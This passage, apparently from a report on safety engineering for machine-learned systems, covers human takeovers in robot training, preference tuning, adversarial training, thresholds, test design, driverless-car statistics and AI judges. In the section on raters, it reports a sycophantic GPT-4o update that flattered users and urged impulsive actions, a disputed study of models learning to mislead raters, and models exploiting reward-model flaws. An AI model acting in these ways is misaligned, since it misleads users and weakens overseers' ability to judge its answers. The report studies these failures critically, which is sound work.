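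Their method therefore restarts the robot from positions where it has just failed and uses the remaining attempts to explore new ones. After a serious mistake, the operator also demonstrates the whole task from the same start. If the robot has dropped an object, a correction only teaches it to pick the object up again, while a full demonstration shows how to avoid dropping it. Together with a model that predicts which movements will succeed, these changes raised the final success rate on three real tasks by 10 to 34 percentage points over HG-DAgger. The method works well when a failure means a dropped object, but developers would need a simulator or a dummy to repeat a near-collision with a pedestrian.

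Takeovers also help with longer jobs. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the company Physical Intelligence that makes espresso, folds laundry and assembles boxes. Training on practice and corrections roughly halved its failures on the hardest tasks, and it made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. Box assembly took two rounds of training, each with 600 unaided attempts and 360 in which an operator could step in. If each supervised attempt lasted the full ten minutes allowed in testing, each round would take 60 hours of an operator's time. The final model folded and labelled about 90% of boxes successfully. Before this training, it had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations.

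### Handing the takeovers to a machine

Several recent projects use a program instead of a person for some or all of the takeovers. *Zetta-RSR* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) began with 300 demonstrations of five household tasks, which lasted 12 hours in total but took people 32 hours to collect. An AI agent then tested the robot's policy in simulation to find where it failed, and took over at those points on the real robot.

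| Training data | Human hours | Success | Success in unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 demonstrations | 32 | 32.8% | 15.2% |
| 600 demonstrations | 64 | 68.4% | 46.8% |
| 300 demonstrations and 1,200 machine-collected attempts | about 38 | 82.8% | 66.8% |

Six more hours of human work were thus more effective than another 32 hours of demonstrations. The AI agent still had to take over from the robot in 33.4% of attempts, down from 57.7%. With a different starting model, the same procedure reached only 57.6% success.

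*UniIntervene* (2026) reports 57% fewer human interventions than HIL-SERL on five real tasks, with a higher success rate. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), robots reached 100% success at least as quickly with automatic takeovers as with human ones on five of six tasks.

These programs correct clumsy movements, and a missed correction usually means only another attempt. A program meant to prevent injuries would have to recognise dangers it had never met, as the Atari Blocker did. *HELP* (2026) keeps people in charge but has a few of them supervise a fleet of robots. Each operator then sees more failures per hour, which is good for training, but is less likely to be looking at the right robot when something suddenly goes wrong.

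### Whether a person can step in soon enough

A person can prevent an accident only if the danger is visible while there is still time to act. Saunders and colleagues call catastrophes that can be prevented just before they happen "locally avoidable" and used only these in their experiment. In Pong, for example, the paddle can turn back just before it enters the forbidden zone. But the decisive error in losing a point may have come hundreds of frames earlier, so to prevent the loss, the overseer would need to be good at the game and judge each move by its long-term consequences.

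The person must also be fast enough. The overseers could take 0.8 seconds per decision because the researchers had slowed the games down. Traffic can't be slowed in the same way, and a car at 100 km/h covers 22 metres in 0.8 seconds. For one task, knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip, Luo and colleagues ruled out live corrections and used 30 recorded demonstrations instead.

People may also wait longer than they need to. Teegavarapu and colleagues studied eight people supervising simulated robots in 24 training runs. The quality of the robot's latest action hardly predicted whether someone would take over. People stepped in after the robot's progress had stalled or reversed. The tasks were harmless, so people had little reason to hurry and might react sooner to a real danger. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that an operator will respond to the first bad action.

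The corrections were worse than ordinary demonstrations from the same kind of people. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore have the robot treat a correction as a hint about what to try, and judge the result by whether the task succeeds. *BEE* (2026) has the robot follow people closely in the parts of a movement that they correct consistently, and gives it more freedom in the rest.

Waiting to intervene can even be the right choice when the aim is to teach. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) found that the timing of takeovers strongly affected learning. Under its guidelines, the operator completes the first three to five attempts for the robot and then lets it explore, sometimes until time runs out. After five failures in a row, the operator demonstrates the whole task again. An overseer who is there to prevent injuries can't let the robot fail five times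 and has to step in sooner.

Researchers can separate the jobs by having a machine handle the protection. In most of Luo and colleagues' assembly tasks, a fast control program limited how hard the arm could press against objects, which made it safe for the robot to try random movements. The operator could let the robot make mistakes without risking the motherboard.

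## Tuning with human feedback, a search for failures and cautious thresholds

An operator can correct a robot by showing it the right movement, but written answers are often easier to judge than to write. A doctor may need half an hour to write an ideal reply to a worried patient, but only a minute to say which of two replies is better. Preference feedback, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on such comparisons. Developers mostly use it on language models that have already learned to write from examples.

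1. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a person, called a rater, picks the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score r that predicts the raters' choices.
3. They tune the first model by reinforcement learning so that its answers earn higher scores.

The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

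If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts that raters will choose each half the time. If one answer scores 1 point higher, it predicts that they will choose that answer 73% of the time, and a 3-point lead raises this to 95%. For each comparison, training minimises −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected). This loss is 0.05 if the preferred answer leads by 3 points and 3.05 if it trails by 3.

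In the last step, developers maximise the average score minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *PrivMedChat* (2026), which applies the method to medical conversations, calls this penalty critical in medicine. Without it, the model can learn to exploit flaws in the reward model, and its answers may become less safe.

### Why a better average can hide a dangerous answer

Suppose tuning raises the score by 1 on 999 questions out of 1,000 and lowers it by 100 on the remaining one. The average still rises by about 0.9, so training favours the change. The penalty for moving away from the original model does not prevent this, because it is also an average. It also does not correct dangerous answers that the original model already gave.

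The gap between two answers' scores depends on how consistently raters prefer one of them, so the scores do not measure harm, either. If 99% of raters prefer answer A, the formula puts it 4.6 points ahead, whether answer B is badly worded or recommends a fatal dose. *ProMedical* (2026) similarly objects that, in medicine, a simple choice between two answers does not record how much better one is or how the rater weighed safety against helpfulness.

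### Doctors as raters

*ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 7,034 medical questions, each with two chatbot answers that ordinary users had already compared. Three doctors then compared each pair. They were unanimous on 55.2% of the pairs (kappa 0.47), compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random. The doctors agreed with the users' choices only 60% to 64% of the time, so a reward model trained on users' preferences would often favour the answer that doctors think is worse.

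The researchers also wanted to record the doctors' reasons. A language model drafted a checklist for each question, one doctor corrected it, and a second had to approve the result. The project paid 111 doctors $24 an hour for a total of 632 hours, or about $15,000. They spent less than five and a half minutes per question, so some of the checks must have been quick. Training a small model on the results raised its score on a set of difficult health questions from 5.2% to 22.9%. This is a large improvement, but the score is again an average and doesn't show whether the worst answers became safer.

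Doctors agree more on factual judgments. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), pairs of doctors had an average kappa of 0.61 when judging whether models' answers were correct. They agreed much less about how difficult the questions were.

Judgements of harm can be especially unreliable. When the three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues rated a chatbot's replies, differences between the replies accounted for only 19% of the variation in their ratings of how severe the harm could be, and 16% for how likely it was. A developer training a model to be safe would most want to rely on these two judgements.

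Replacing the strictest and most lenient raters may not help. Borgohain and Mariathas found that which doctor rated an answer explained only 2.4% of the variation in whether it met a given criterion. Most of the variation came from the particular case. They also tried to predict which cases doctors would dispute, using features such as answer length, but did only slightly better than chance. Developers would therefore struggle to identify contested cases in advance and send only those to extra raters.

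Breaking a judgement into yes-or-no questions may make it more consistent. *RubricsTree* (2026) reports that this raised agreement (kappa) between an automatic scorer and a panel of six medical experts from 0.43 to 0.79. The comparison does not show whether the experts agreed more with one another.

Comparisons are less informative when both answers look equally accurate. Clinicians in *ResidencyRL* (2026) preferred a model trained in simulated clinics to its predecessor on most qualities, but 77.3% of their ratings on whether the models had invented facts were ties. *ResidencyRL* concludes that both models rarely invent anything, but the clinicians would also have given tied ratings if they had missed errors in both.

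### When raters cannot tell which answer is right

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that preference feedback depends on raters being able to recognise a good answer. If a wrong answer sounds more convincing than the right one, raters choose it, the reward model gives it a higher score, and tuning produces more answers like it.

The best-known experiment on this problem is disputed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to check a model's answer to a question about a long text. After the model was tuned on preference data from a public chatbot site, people approved 9.4 percentage points more of its answers, although the answers were hardly more accurate. On questions the model got wrong both before and after tuning, the share of answers people accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%.

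Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later inspected the original experiment's code for their ICLR Blogposts article, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the program had cut the texts so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model had not seen the texts, so it could reward answers only for how they sounded. When they supplied the full texts and used a newer model, tuning raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of the three setups and did not repeat the tests with people. They still accept that training on human approval can encourage a model to mislead, but the original experiment is poor evidence of how often this happens.

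An update to GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's commercial chatbot models, is a clearer example. OpenAI released it in April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admitted that the updated model tried to please users by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, it said that the changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. The usual evaluations and small user tests found nothing wrong, according to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*. Some expert testers had disliked the model's style, but OpenAI released it because the test results were good.

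Expertise helps only while the expert knows more than the model about the question. In 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4, since replaced by stronger models, outperformed doctors on a set of clinical tasks, even when the doctors had unlimited time and could search the web (The Decoder, *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*). If a model is right where most doctors are wrong, training it on their preferences will teach it to repeat their mistake.

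Developers may not notice that their preference data is poor. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed some of the choices in a public dataset and trained reward models on the result. Reversing 10% of the choices cut the reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, too little for most quality checks to catch. Reversing half of them left the data with no information about which answers people preferred. Wu then used the reward model trained on the half-reversed data to choose the best of up to 64 answers. A model trained on the original data rated these choices no better than random ones, but the score the first model gave its chosen answer kept rising as the number of answers grew.

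Asking raters to explain their choices is a weak safeguard. Wu had 50 online workers choose between chatbot answers and justify their choices. In 200 cases, the page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and they objected only 9% of the time. This shows that people can give a plausible reason for a choice they never made. It doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because real rating software does not swap answers.

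### Paying people to make a model fail

Raters mostly see ordinary answers, which include few of a model's rare failures. Developers can instead pay people to look for failures and then train the model on what they find, a method called adversarial training. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tested it at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their models were tiny by today's standards, but the experiment shows in detail what such a search can achieve.

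"Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability" defines high-stakes reliability as avoiding even a single catastrophic failure in use while still performing well on average. It assumes that people can recognise a catastrophe reliably but can check only tens of thousands of examples during training, while the model may later produce hundreds of millions. Because no test can confirm a failure rate of zero, the paper instead measures the failure rate on examples designed to cause failures and the time a person needs to find a new example of this kind.

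The researchers chose a harmless task that non-experts could judge. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one. A classifier then had to block any sentence that introduced an injury at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. They called it a "catastrophe" when the classifier let such a sentence through.

More than 100 people labelled examples, although 25 of them did over 95% of the work. The researchers trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled story excerpts, about 10% of them injurious, and then ran three rounds of attack and retraining.

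1. Contractors wrote injurious excerpts that the classifier scored as safe. This produced 1,492 training examples.
2. A language model paraphrased the contractors' examples, and the researchers kept the versions that still got past the classifier. This added 12,514 examples, but people judged only 21% of them injurious.
3. Contractors rewrote injurious excerpts with a search tool, which highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements. This added 4,904 examples, 62% of them injurious.

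After each round, the researchers removed one ordinary example for every example they had added, so that any improvement would come from better examples and not from a larger dataset.

Contractors using the search tool took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the first classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44. Finding a failure took about twice as long in the final classifier, but anyone willing to spend an hour would probably still find one.

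The remaining failures tended to be milder and more ambiguous, but this finding is based on one researcher's ratings of ten examples per classifier. The contractors' habits also limited the search. When the researchers themselves attacked the classifiers, they used different strategies and found more blatant failures. Contractors may take longer to find a failure simply because they don't think to look for it.

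The three rounds of adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. At the very cautious thresholds the researchers used, the first and final classifiers each missed two of 2,447 injurious sentences. Adversarial training can still be worthwhile if someone is likely to attack the system, or if its users will eventually produce the unusual cases that the contractors invented. Judging from this experiment, it protects against failures resembling the ones people found.

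In 2025, the National Academies still considered vulnerability to attack an unsolved problem. On RobustBench, a standard test in which an attacker alters images to fool a classifier, the best models classified little more than 70% of the images correctly. The committee recommends that the testing team design its own attacks on every machine-learned component, and that software search for more automatically. Attacks on images usually change pixels slightly, so these results are weak evidence of how well people can find failures in written text.

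### Setting a cautious threshold

Ziegler and colleagues achieved most of their reliability on ordinary stories by setting a very low threshold. The final classifier blocked any sentence that scored above 0.18%. They chose this threshold by having people compare the quality of filtered and unfiltered sentences, without regard to injury, and looking for the lowest threshold that barely reduced quality. People preferred the filtered sentence 49.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if filtering made no difference.

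Two misses among 2,447 is a rate of 0.08%, but so small a count depends heavily on chance. If the true rate were 0.3%, about one test in 40 would still have two misses or fewer. The researchers also estimated that, with the final system, about two sentences in 100,000 in the finished stories would contain an injury. That is low for a story generator but about 20,000 times the one-in-a-billion rate commonly required of safety-critical systems.

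The drawback was that the classifier also blocked 24.5% of the harmless sentences, which in the test set came to almost ten for every injurious one it caught. This hardly mattered, because the language model could replace a blocked sentence within moments, without the reader knowing.

A clinic can't replace a patient with a safer one. If the London breast-screening model had flagged 24.5% of the healthy women in its main test, it would have given about 28,000 false alarms, compared with about 5,500 from the first human reader. Each would have meant more work for radiologists and an anxious wait for a healthy woman. Caution has drawbacks in transport too. The National Academies describe systems that detect when a vehicle has left its operating domain, for instance because of fog. They should catch essentially every departure, but a car that stops whenever there might be fog is of little use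 and could cause an accident.

Caution therefore has the smallest downside when a rejected output is easy to replace and the model's scores separate dangerous cases well from safe ones. Before choosing a threshold, a team can calculate whether it has enough staff to check the cases that would be flagged in a normal week. If it doesn't, it can raise the threshold, hire more reviewers, add a cheap second test, or use the model only for the kinds of cases where it separates dangerous from safe well.

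Ziegler and colleagues warn that strict thresholds may not work as well for open-ended writing. A system that answers medical questions, for instance, can't avoid every mention of injury. Their quality measure was also an average, so it could be high even if the filter blocked nearly every reasonable continuation of a few stories.

### Making some errors count more in training

While a threshold is applied after training, cost-sensitive training makes some errors count for more as the model learns. In the earlier pedestrian-detector example, ordinary training accepted 20 more misses in fog in exchange for 25 fewer elsewhere. If each miss in fog counts ten times as much, that change adds 200 to the weighted total and removes only 25, so training avoids it.

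With only two possible answers, heavier weights often have much the same effect as a lower threshold. If positive cases count w times as much as negative ones, a model that fits the data perfectly will give a case with true probability q a score of

wq / (wq + 1 − q).

With w = 500, a case that has a 0.2% chance of being positive gets a score of about 50%. Flagging everything above 50% then gives the same result as training without weights and flagging everything above 0.2%. Weights change the result when the model cannot fit all the data well, because they determine which cases it fits best. Weighted scores are also no longer probabilities, so developers who use both weights and a low threshold may adjust twice for the harm of missing a positive.

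Ziegler and colleagues found little benefit from giving some examples or errors more weight in training. Repeating injurious examples up to five times in the training data seemed to help in an early trial, but the difference could have been chance. They also designed training penalties that focused on scores near the threshold and on missed injuries. The resulting classifiers behaved much like the ordinary ones, though the researchers did not test this rigorously. Repeating an example also repeats any mistake in its label, so the rare dangerous cases need the most careful labelling.

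### Tuning too often on the same cases

Developers need validation cases to compare the options for every choice described here, from the threshold to the weights. If they keep using the same cases, they begin to choose options that did well by chance. Suppose they train 25 models that all miss 10% of dangerous cases, and test each on the same 200 dangerous cases. The average model will miss 20. If the models' errors are independent, the luckiest will miss only about 12, so the developers will choose a model that appears to miss 6% but actually misses 10%. Models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces this effect but rarely removes it.

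This is called overfitting to the validation data, and it can happen even if no model is trained on those cases, because the developers base their choices on the validation results. A team that looks at its validation errors every week, adjusts something and tests again is also choosing from many models, even if it never keeps more than one.

Training directly on test material has a stronger effect. In a pilot study, Lyu and colleagues trained a model on answers written to satisfy the marking criteria for 3,000 health questions. Its score on those questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but its score on 2,000 others did not improve lastingly. Anyone who tested it only on the first set would have concluded that it had become better at giving medical advice.

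The remedy is to keep a separate test set and use it only after making every choice. Ziegler and colleagues trained 25 versions of each classifier and used validation data to select the one that missed the fewest injuries. They then collected 100,033 new excerpts for the final test. A software bug had put 15 rewritten validation excerpts into the training data, but it did not affect the test set, and correcting it did not change which versions they selected.

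Tests built from failures that people deliberately searched for also need replacing. The final classifier caught most of the failures that contractors had found in earlier versions, but it had trained on very similar examples, so only a new search could show how easily it still failed.

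## Testing: who decides what is correct, and how many cases are enough

A test compares a model's answers with a reference standard, the best available determination of the correct answer for each case. If the reference standard is wrong, the score will be wrong. The test also needs enough cases to detect rare failures, because a model that rarely fails can get a perfect score on a small test.

### Where the correct answers come from

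Sometimes the reference standard is the opinion of an expert panel. *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026) used 300 cases from South African public hospitals. Two specialists studied each case separately, then met to agree on a diagnosis. They scored the diagnoses of ward doctors and language models against their own. Such a panel can use everything in the patient's file, but its members may share a mistake, and they can also overlook things. One panel rated a model's diagnosis as dangerous for leaving out tuberculosis, although the model had listed it.

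A laboratory result does not depend on anyone's reading of a scan. But doctors mainly test patients who already look ill, so those with the least obvious disease may never be tested. This can happen with breast cancers that screening readers miss.

Following patients over time reveals many of these misses, but some patients can't be traced, and a disease found later may have begun after the test. Treatment also changes outcomes. If a doctor prescribes antibiotics because a model warned of an infection, and the patient stays well, the outcome doesn't show whether the warning was right.

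Knowing the outcome can also change what counts as correct. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, the plan for a study in Rwanda, uses two reference standards for referral decisions. Panels of three doctors judge each decision from the transcript of the first consultation, then again with information from 5 or 14 days later. A health worker who sends a child with a mild fever home may have decided sensibly by the first standard and wrongly by the second. The second standard is better for counting harm, though less fair to the health worker.

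### What wrong test labels do to a score

Suppose each case has two possible answers, a model gets a fraction e of them wrong, and a fraction w of the test labels is wrong. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, the model and the label disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. The test therefore reports an error rate of

e(1 − w) + w(1 − e) = e + w − 2ew.

If 3% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect model appears to err on 3% of cases. A model that actually errs on 1% appears to err on 3.9%. Halving its actual errors lowers the reported figure only to 3.5%, a change developers could easily dismiss as chance.

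Labelling errors distort test results more when the condition is rare. If 100 of 10,000 patients have a disease and the labellers wrongly mark 1% of the healthy ones as ill, the test set has 199 "ill" patients, 99 of them healthy. A perfect model flags only the 100 who are really ill, so it appears to miss about half of all cases.

Wrong labels in a test set can also inflate a model's score, as happens when experts label the set starting from machine drafts. The same can happen if the people who labelled the training data also label the test set, and a better model then loses points for avoiding their mistakes.

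A fair check of the labels includes a random sample of the cases where the model and the label agree, as well as those where they disagree. Re-examining only the disagreements takes less effort, but the resulting corrections can only raise the model's score.

### Why a separate team should collect the test data

The National Academies advise having a separate team specify and collect the test data. A learned component has no full written specification. Its training examples define what it should do, so any gap in them is also a gap in the specification. If the builders divide one collection of images into a training set and a test set, both will have the same gaps. The National Academies describe a bear-or-dog classifier that relied on snow in the background to identify bears. Test photographs from the same collection would probably show bears in snow too, so the system would do well on them.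 A second team gathering its own photographs would be more likely to include a bear on grass. Testers can also change the backgrounds of existing photographs and check whether the system's answers change.

A separate team can also keep its test cases secret, so the builders cannot tune the model to them. But a separate team does not help much if it uses the same hospital's scans or the same few experts as the builders.

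### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each case, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean test, testers usually look for the p that would produce one only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

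p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, testers who see no failures in n independent cases can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 cases without a failure. If a person needs 30 seconds to judge each one, that is 2,500 hours of work, or more than a year for one full-time judge. Showing the one-in-a-billion rate common in safety engineering would take 3 billion cases and 25 million hours.

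A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the team would need about 474,000 cases instead of 300,000. Even a model with a true failure rate of 1 in a million, ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300,000 cases.

The cases must also be independent. A team that takes 300,000 frames from 100 drives has tested far fewer than 300,000 separate situations, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. And the rule assumes that the judges notice every failure. If they notice only 80%, a clean result shows a rate below 3/(0.8n), and the team needs 375,000 cases instead of 300,000. If judges raise one false alarm per 1,000 cases, somebody would also have to investigate 300 apparent failures in 300,000 cases.

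### How many miles a driverless car must drive

Kalra and Paddock applied similar statistics to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). In 2024, there were about 1.2 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate was lower than that of human drivers.

That is the easiest case. If the cars did kill people, but 20% less often than human drivers, they would have to drive about 5.6 billion miles for an even chance of showing the difference at the same level of confidence. Kalra and Paddock estimated that demonstrating safety in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. They concluded that test driving alone could not prove the cars safe before release, because existing fleets would have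 needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far.

Ten years later, there is strong evidence on injuries but not yet on deaths. Waymo, which runs taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its comparison with human drivers covers city streets in the same areas. Waymo had three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. Crashes with any injury were 82% less frequent, at 0.67 per million miles compared with 3.77.

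Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. The 250-million-mile figure assumes no deaths. One death would raise it to about 395 million miles, even if another driver caused the crash, because the comparison counts crashes regardless of fault.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study, shows how much these comparisons depend on labelling. Companies had to report even trivial bumps to federal regulators, while human drivers often don't report crashes at all. The researchers therefore read the description of each collision reported up to the end of 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. At least two of the three had to agree, and they discussed the cases where this didn't happen. The table shows how Waymo's crash rate over about 50 million driverless miles changes depending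 on which collisions are counted. The first and last rates are calculated from the study's counts.

| Collisions counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers (4.06) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported collisions on public roads | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Those the police would certainly or possibly have heard about | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Only the certain ones | 25 | 0.5 | 88% lower |

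The study uses the middle row as its result, which is reasonable because the human figure includes only crashes that police recorded. However, the researchers knew whose cars they were judging, and many descriptions lacked detail. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement and found them in 68% of the collisions they had labelled "reportable", 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the others. This shows that the labels were not arbitrary.

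Injury rates also favour driverless cars because the cars sometimes carry nobody who could be hurt, which is unrelated to driving skill. The Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes in the middle row.

Both comparisons leave out freeways. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, as Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Three cars had driven into an active construction closure six days earlier, and another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and to changes by Waymo, but its cars kept entering construction zones. The 271 million miles rarely included this situation, so they don't show that the cars handle it safely.

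### What scenario tests and simulation can save

Alternatives to more test driving include simulators, scenario tests and pilot studies, according to Automotive Fleet's report on the RAND research. They all save work by relying on something the testers believe they already know.

In stratified sampling, testers divide the cases into groups and test a larger share of difficult cases than normal use contains. Suppose 1% of a model's cases are difficult, and the testers assume that it never fails on the rest. To keep the overall failure rate below 1 in 100,000, the model must fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the difficult cases. By the rule of three, showing this takes 3,000 difficult cases without a failure, instead of 300,000 cases from normal use, and 25 hours of judging instead of 2,500.

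Almost all of the saving comes from the assumption about the easy cases. If the model fails on one in 50,000 of them, its overall failure rate is about twice the limit, and testing the 3,000 difficult cases will not reveal this. Testers need about 297,000 easy cases to get evidence for the assumption, which eliminates the saving.

Scenario tests extend this idea to a whole operating domain by measuring the error rate in each situation, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing in rain. They reveal errors in a rare situation only if somebody has thought to include it. To test how a system reacts to unknown objects, engineers can hold back some kinds of object during training and see whether the system recognises them as new. The National Academies point out that this works only if the objects held back resemble those the system will encounter later, which nobody can check before release.

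Simulation makes dangerous situations easy to repeat. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the software avoids fatal mistakes that human drivers make. But because the sample consists of human crashes, it cannot show how often the software would cause a crash that a human driver would not.

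Simulated images and road users differ from real ones, so a model can pass in the simulator and fail on the road. Engineers can estimate the difference by running the same scenarios in both, but they can't safely do this for the most dangerous ones.

### Safety drivers

Before a car drives alone, developers usually test it on public roads with a safety driver, a trained person behind the wheel who watches the road and takes over if the car is about to do something dangerous. The takeovers protect the public and give developers labeled examples of the software's failures.

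Safety drivers also make the crash record harder to interpret. If the safety driver brakes, nobody knows for certain whether the car would have stopped by itself. Engineers can replay the situation in simulation to find out. Teoh and colleagues counted a crash against the software if the supervisor had taken over only to try to avoid it. But if a supervised fleet has no crashes, the reason may be good software or good safety drivers.

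Supervising self-driving software becomes harder as the software improves. If a car makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and averages 25 mph, its supervisor watches for 400 hours between mistakes and then may have a few seconds to react.

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. The safety driver was looking at a mobile phone and had been distracted by it throughout the trip. The board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

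The investigators named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but they also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and having no adequate means of countering complacency, the loss of attention that comes from watching a machine that usually works. Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one some months earlier. An inward-facing camera recorded the operator, but nobody checked the recording in time to intervene.

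By 2026, developers had to decide when a car no longer needed a supervisor, and they could not settle this from crash statistics in advance. Waymo describes first listing possible hazards and setting a pass mark for each. It tests every new version of its hardware and software against these criteria. One test compares the car with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger, a higher standard than the average motorist. Waymo then writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. After release, it uses the crash record to check whether the process worked.

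The weak point is that the company chooses the hazards and pass marks. The decision to remove the supervisor applies to particular roads and can be reversed. After California's order, Waymo stopped carrying passengers on freeways in all its markets, but Sataua reports that it continued freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel. Its driverless cars can still send remote staff a request for help in unusual situations.

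### Whether AI judges can replace human ones

An AI judge is a language model that grades another model's answers. In a study in Rwanda, grading one English answer cost up to 12 cents with an AI judge and $9.17 with a clinician. At those prices, grading 300,000 answers would cost about $35,000 with an AI judge and $2.75 million with clinicians.

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI judges with six clinicians. Both groups scored answers to community health workers' questions, using a five-point scale for each of 11 criteria. The researchers counted a judge as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, met this standard on four criteria, and the best weighted combination of judges met it on five. GPT-5 was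 too harsh on eight criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on eight.

The AI judges failed most clearly at detecting demographic bias. Local clinicians thought some answers might treat groups of patients unfairly, but nearly all the judges gave every answer a perfect score. Combining judges could not help, because they all missed the same problem. Most also did worse when grading answers in Kinyarwanda, the national language.

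The clinicians were an inconsistent standard too. Average agreement (kappa) was 0.32 between pairs of clinicians, 0.53 between pairs of AI judges, and only 0.22 between a clinician and an AI judge. The clinicians also favoured answers written by people more strongly than the AI judges favoured answers from their own model families.

The South African study suggests the opposite. Rouillard and colleagues had a jury of three AI models score diagnoses that the specialist panels had already scored. Among diagnoses the specialists considered potentially harmful, the jury rated 4.2% as much safer, by at least three points out of five. A second human panel did so for 16.7%, but it re-scored only 30 diagnoses, and its figure is based on at most two such errors.

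The two studies probably differ because of what the judges received. In South Africa, the jury had the specialists' diagnosis and reasoning and only had to compare another diagnosis with them. In Rwanda, the judges had general criteria and needed to supply the medical and local knowledge themselves. Williams and colleagues mention another test, OpenAI's HealthBench, for which doctors wrote specific requirements for each case. In that test, an AI judge matched doctors on all 34 criteria examined.

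Experts may therefore need to do the difficult work only once per case instead of once per answer. In South Africa, the specialists' work on 300 cases let the jury grade 3,034 diagnoses by AI models. Rouillard and colleagues also suggest using the jury to pick out risky diagnoses for experts to review, a form of stratified sampling.

*DistressBench* (2026), a test of replies to people in crisis, found that a panel of three AI judges agreed with individual clinicians more (kappa 0.73) than the clinicians agreed with one another (0.64). This doesn't show that the AI judges are more expert than the clinicians. The panel's verdict was a majority vote, which removes some individual errors, and a majority vote of three clinicians would do the same.

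Graders can disagree most about safety. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), an AI jury and clinicians gave scores within one point of each other 93% of the time for conversation quality, but only 79% of the time for clinical safety. The jury scored safety almost a full point lower on average. Scoring too strictly is better than scoring too leniently if people review the conversations the jury marks down, though it gives them more to review.

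AI judges may also prefer machine-written text. *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications* found that GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 all favoured an AI system's replies to patients over replies drafted by clinicians. Rouillard and colleagues tested newer models and found no sign that these judges favoured diagnoses from models by the same maker. AI judges sometimes catch errors that human reviewers miss. In one example from *Artificial Authority*, a review of AI judges in healthcare, a GPT-4o judge identified wrongly included drugs.

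Developers have since replaced all these models with stronger ones, so the results probably understate what AI judges can now do. But someone still has to show that a new judge is good enough. By the rule of three, to show that it misses fewer than 1% of dangerous answers, it must catch every one of about 300 answers that experts have confirmed are dangerous. When dangerous answers are rare, finding those 300 may be most of the work.

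### Monitoring and retraining after release

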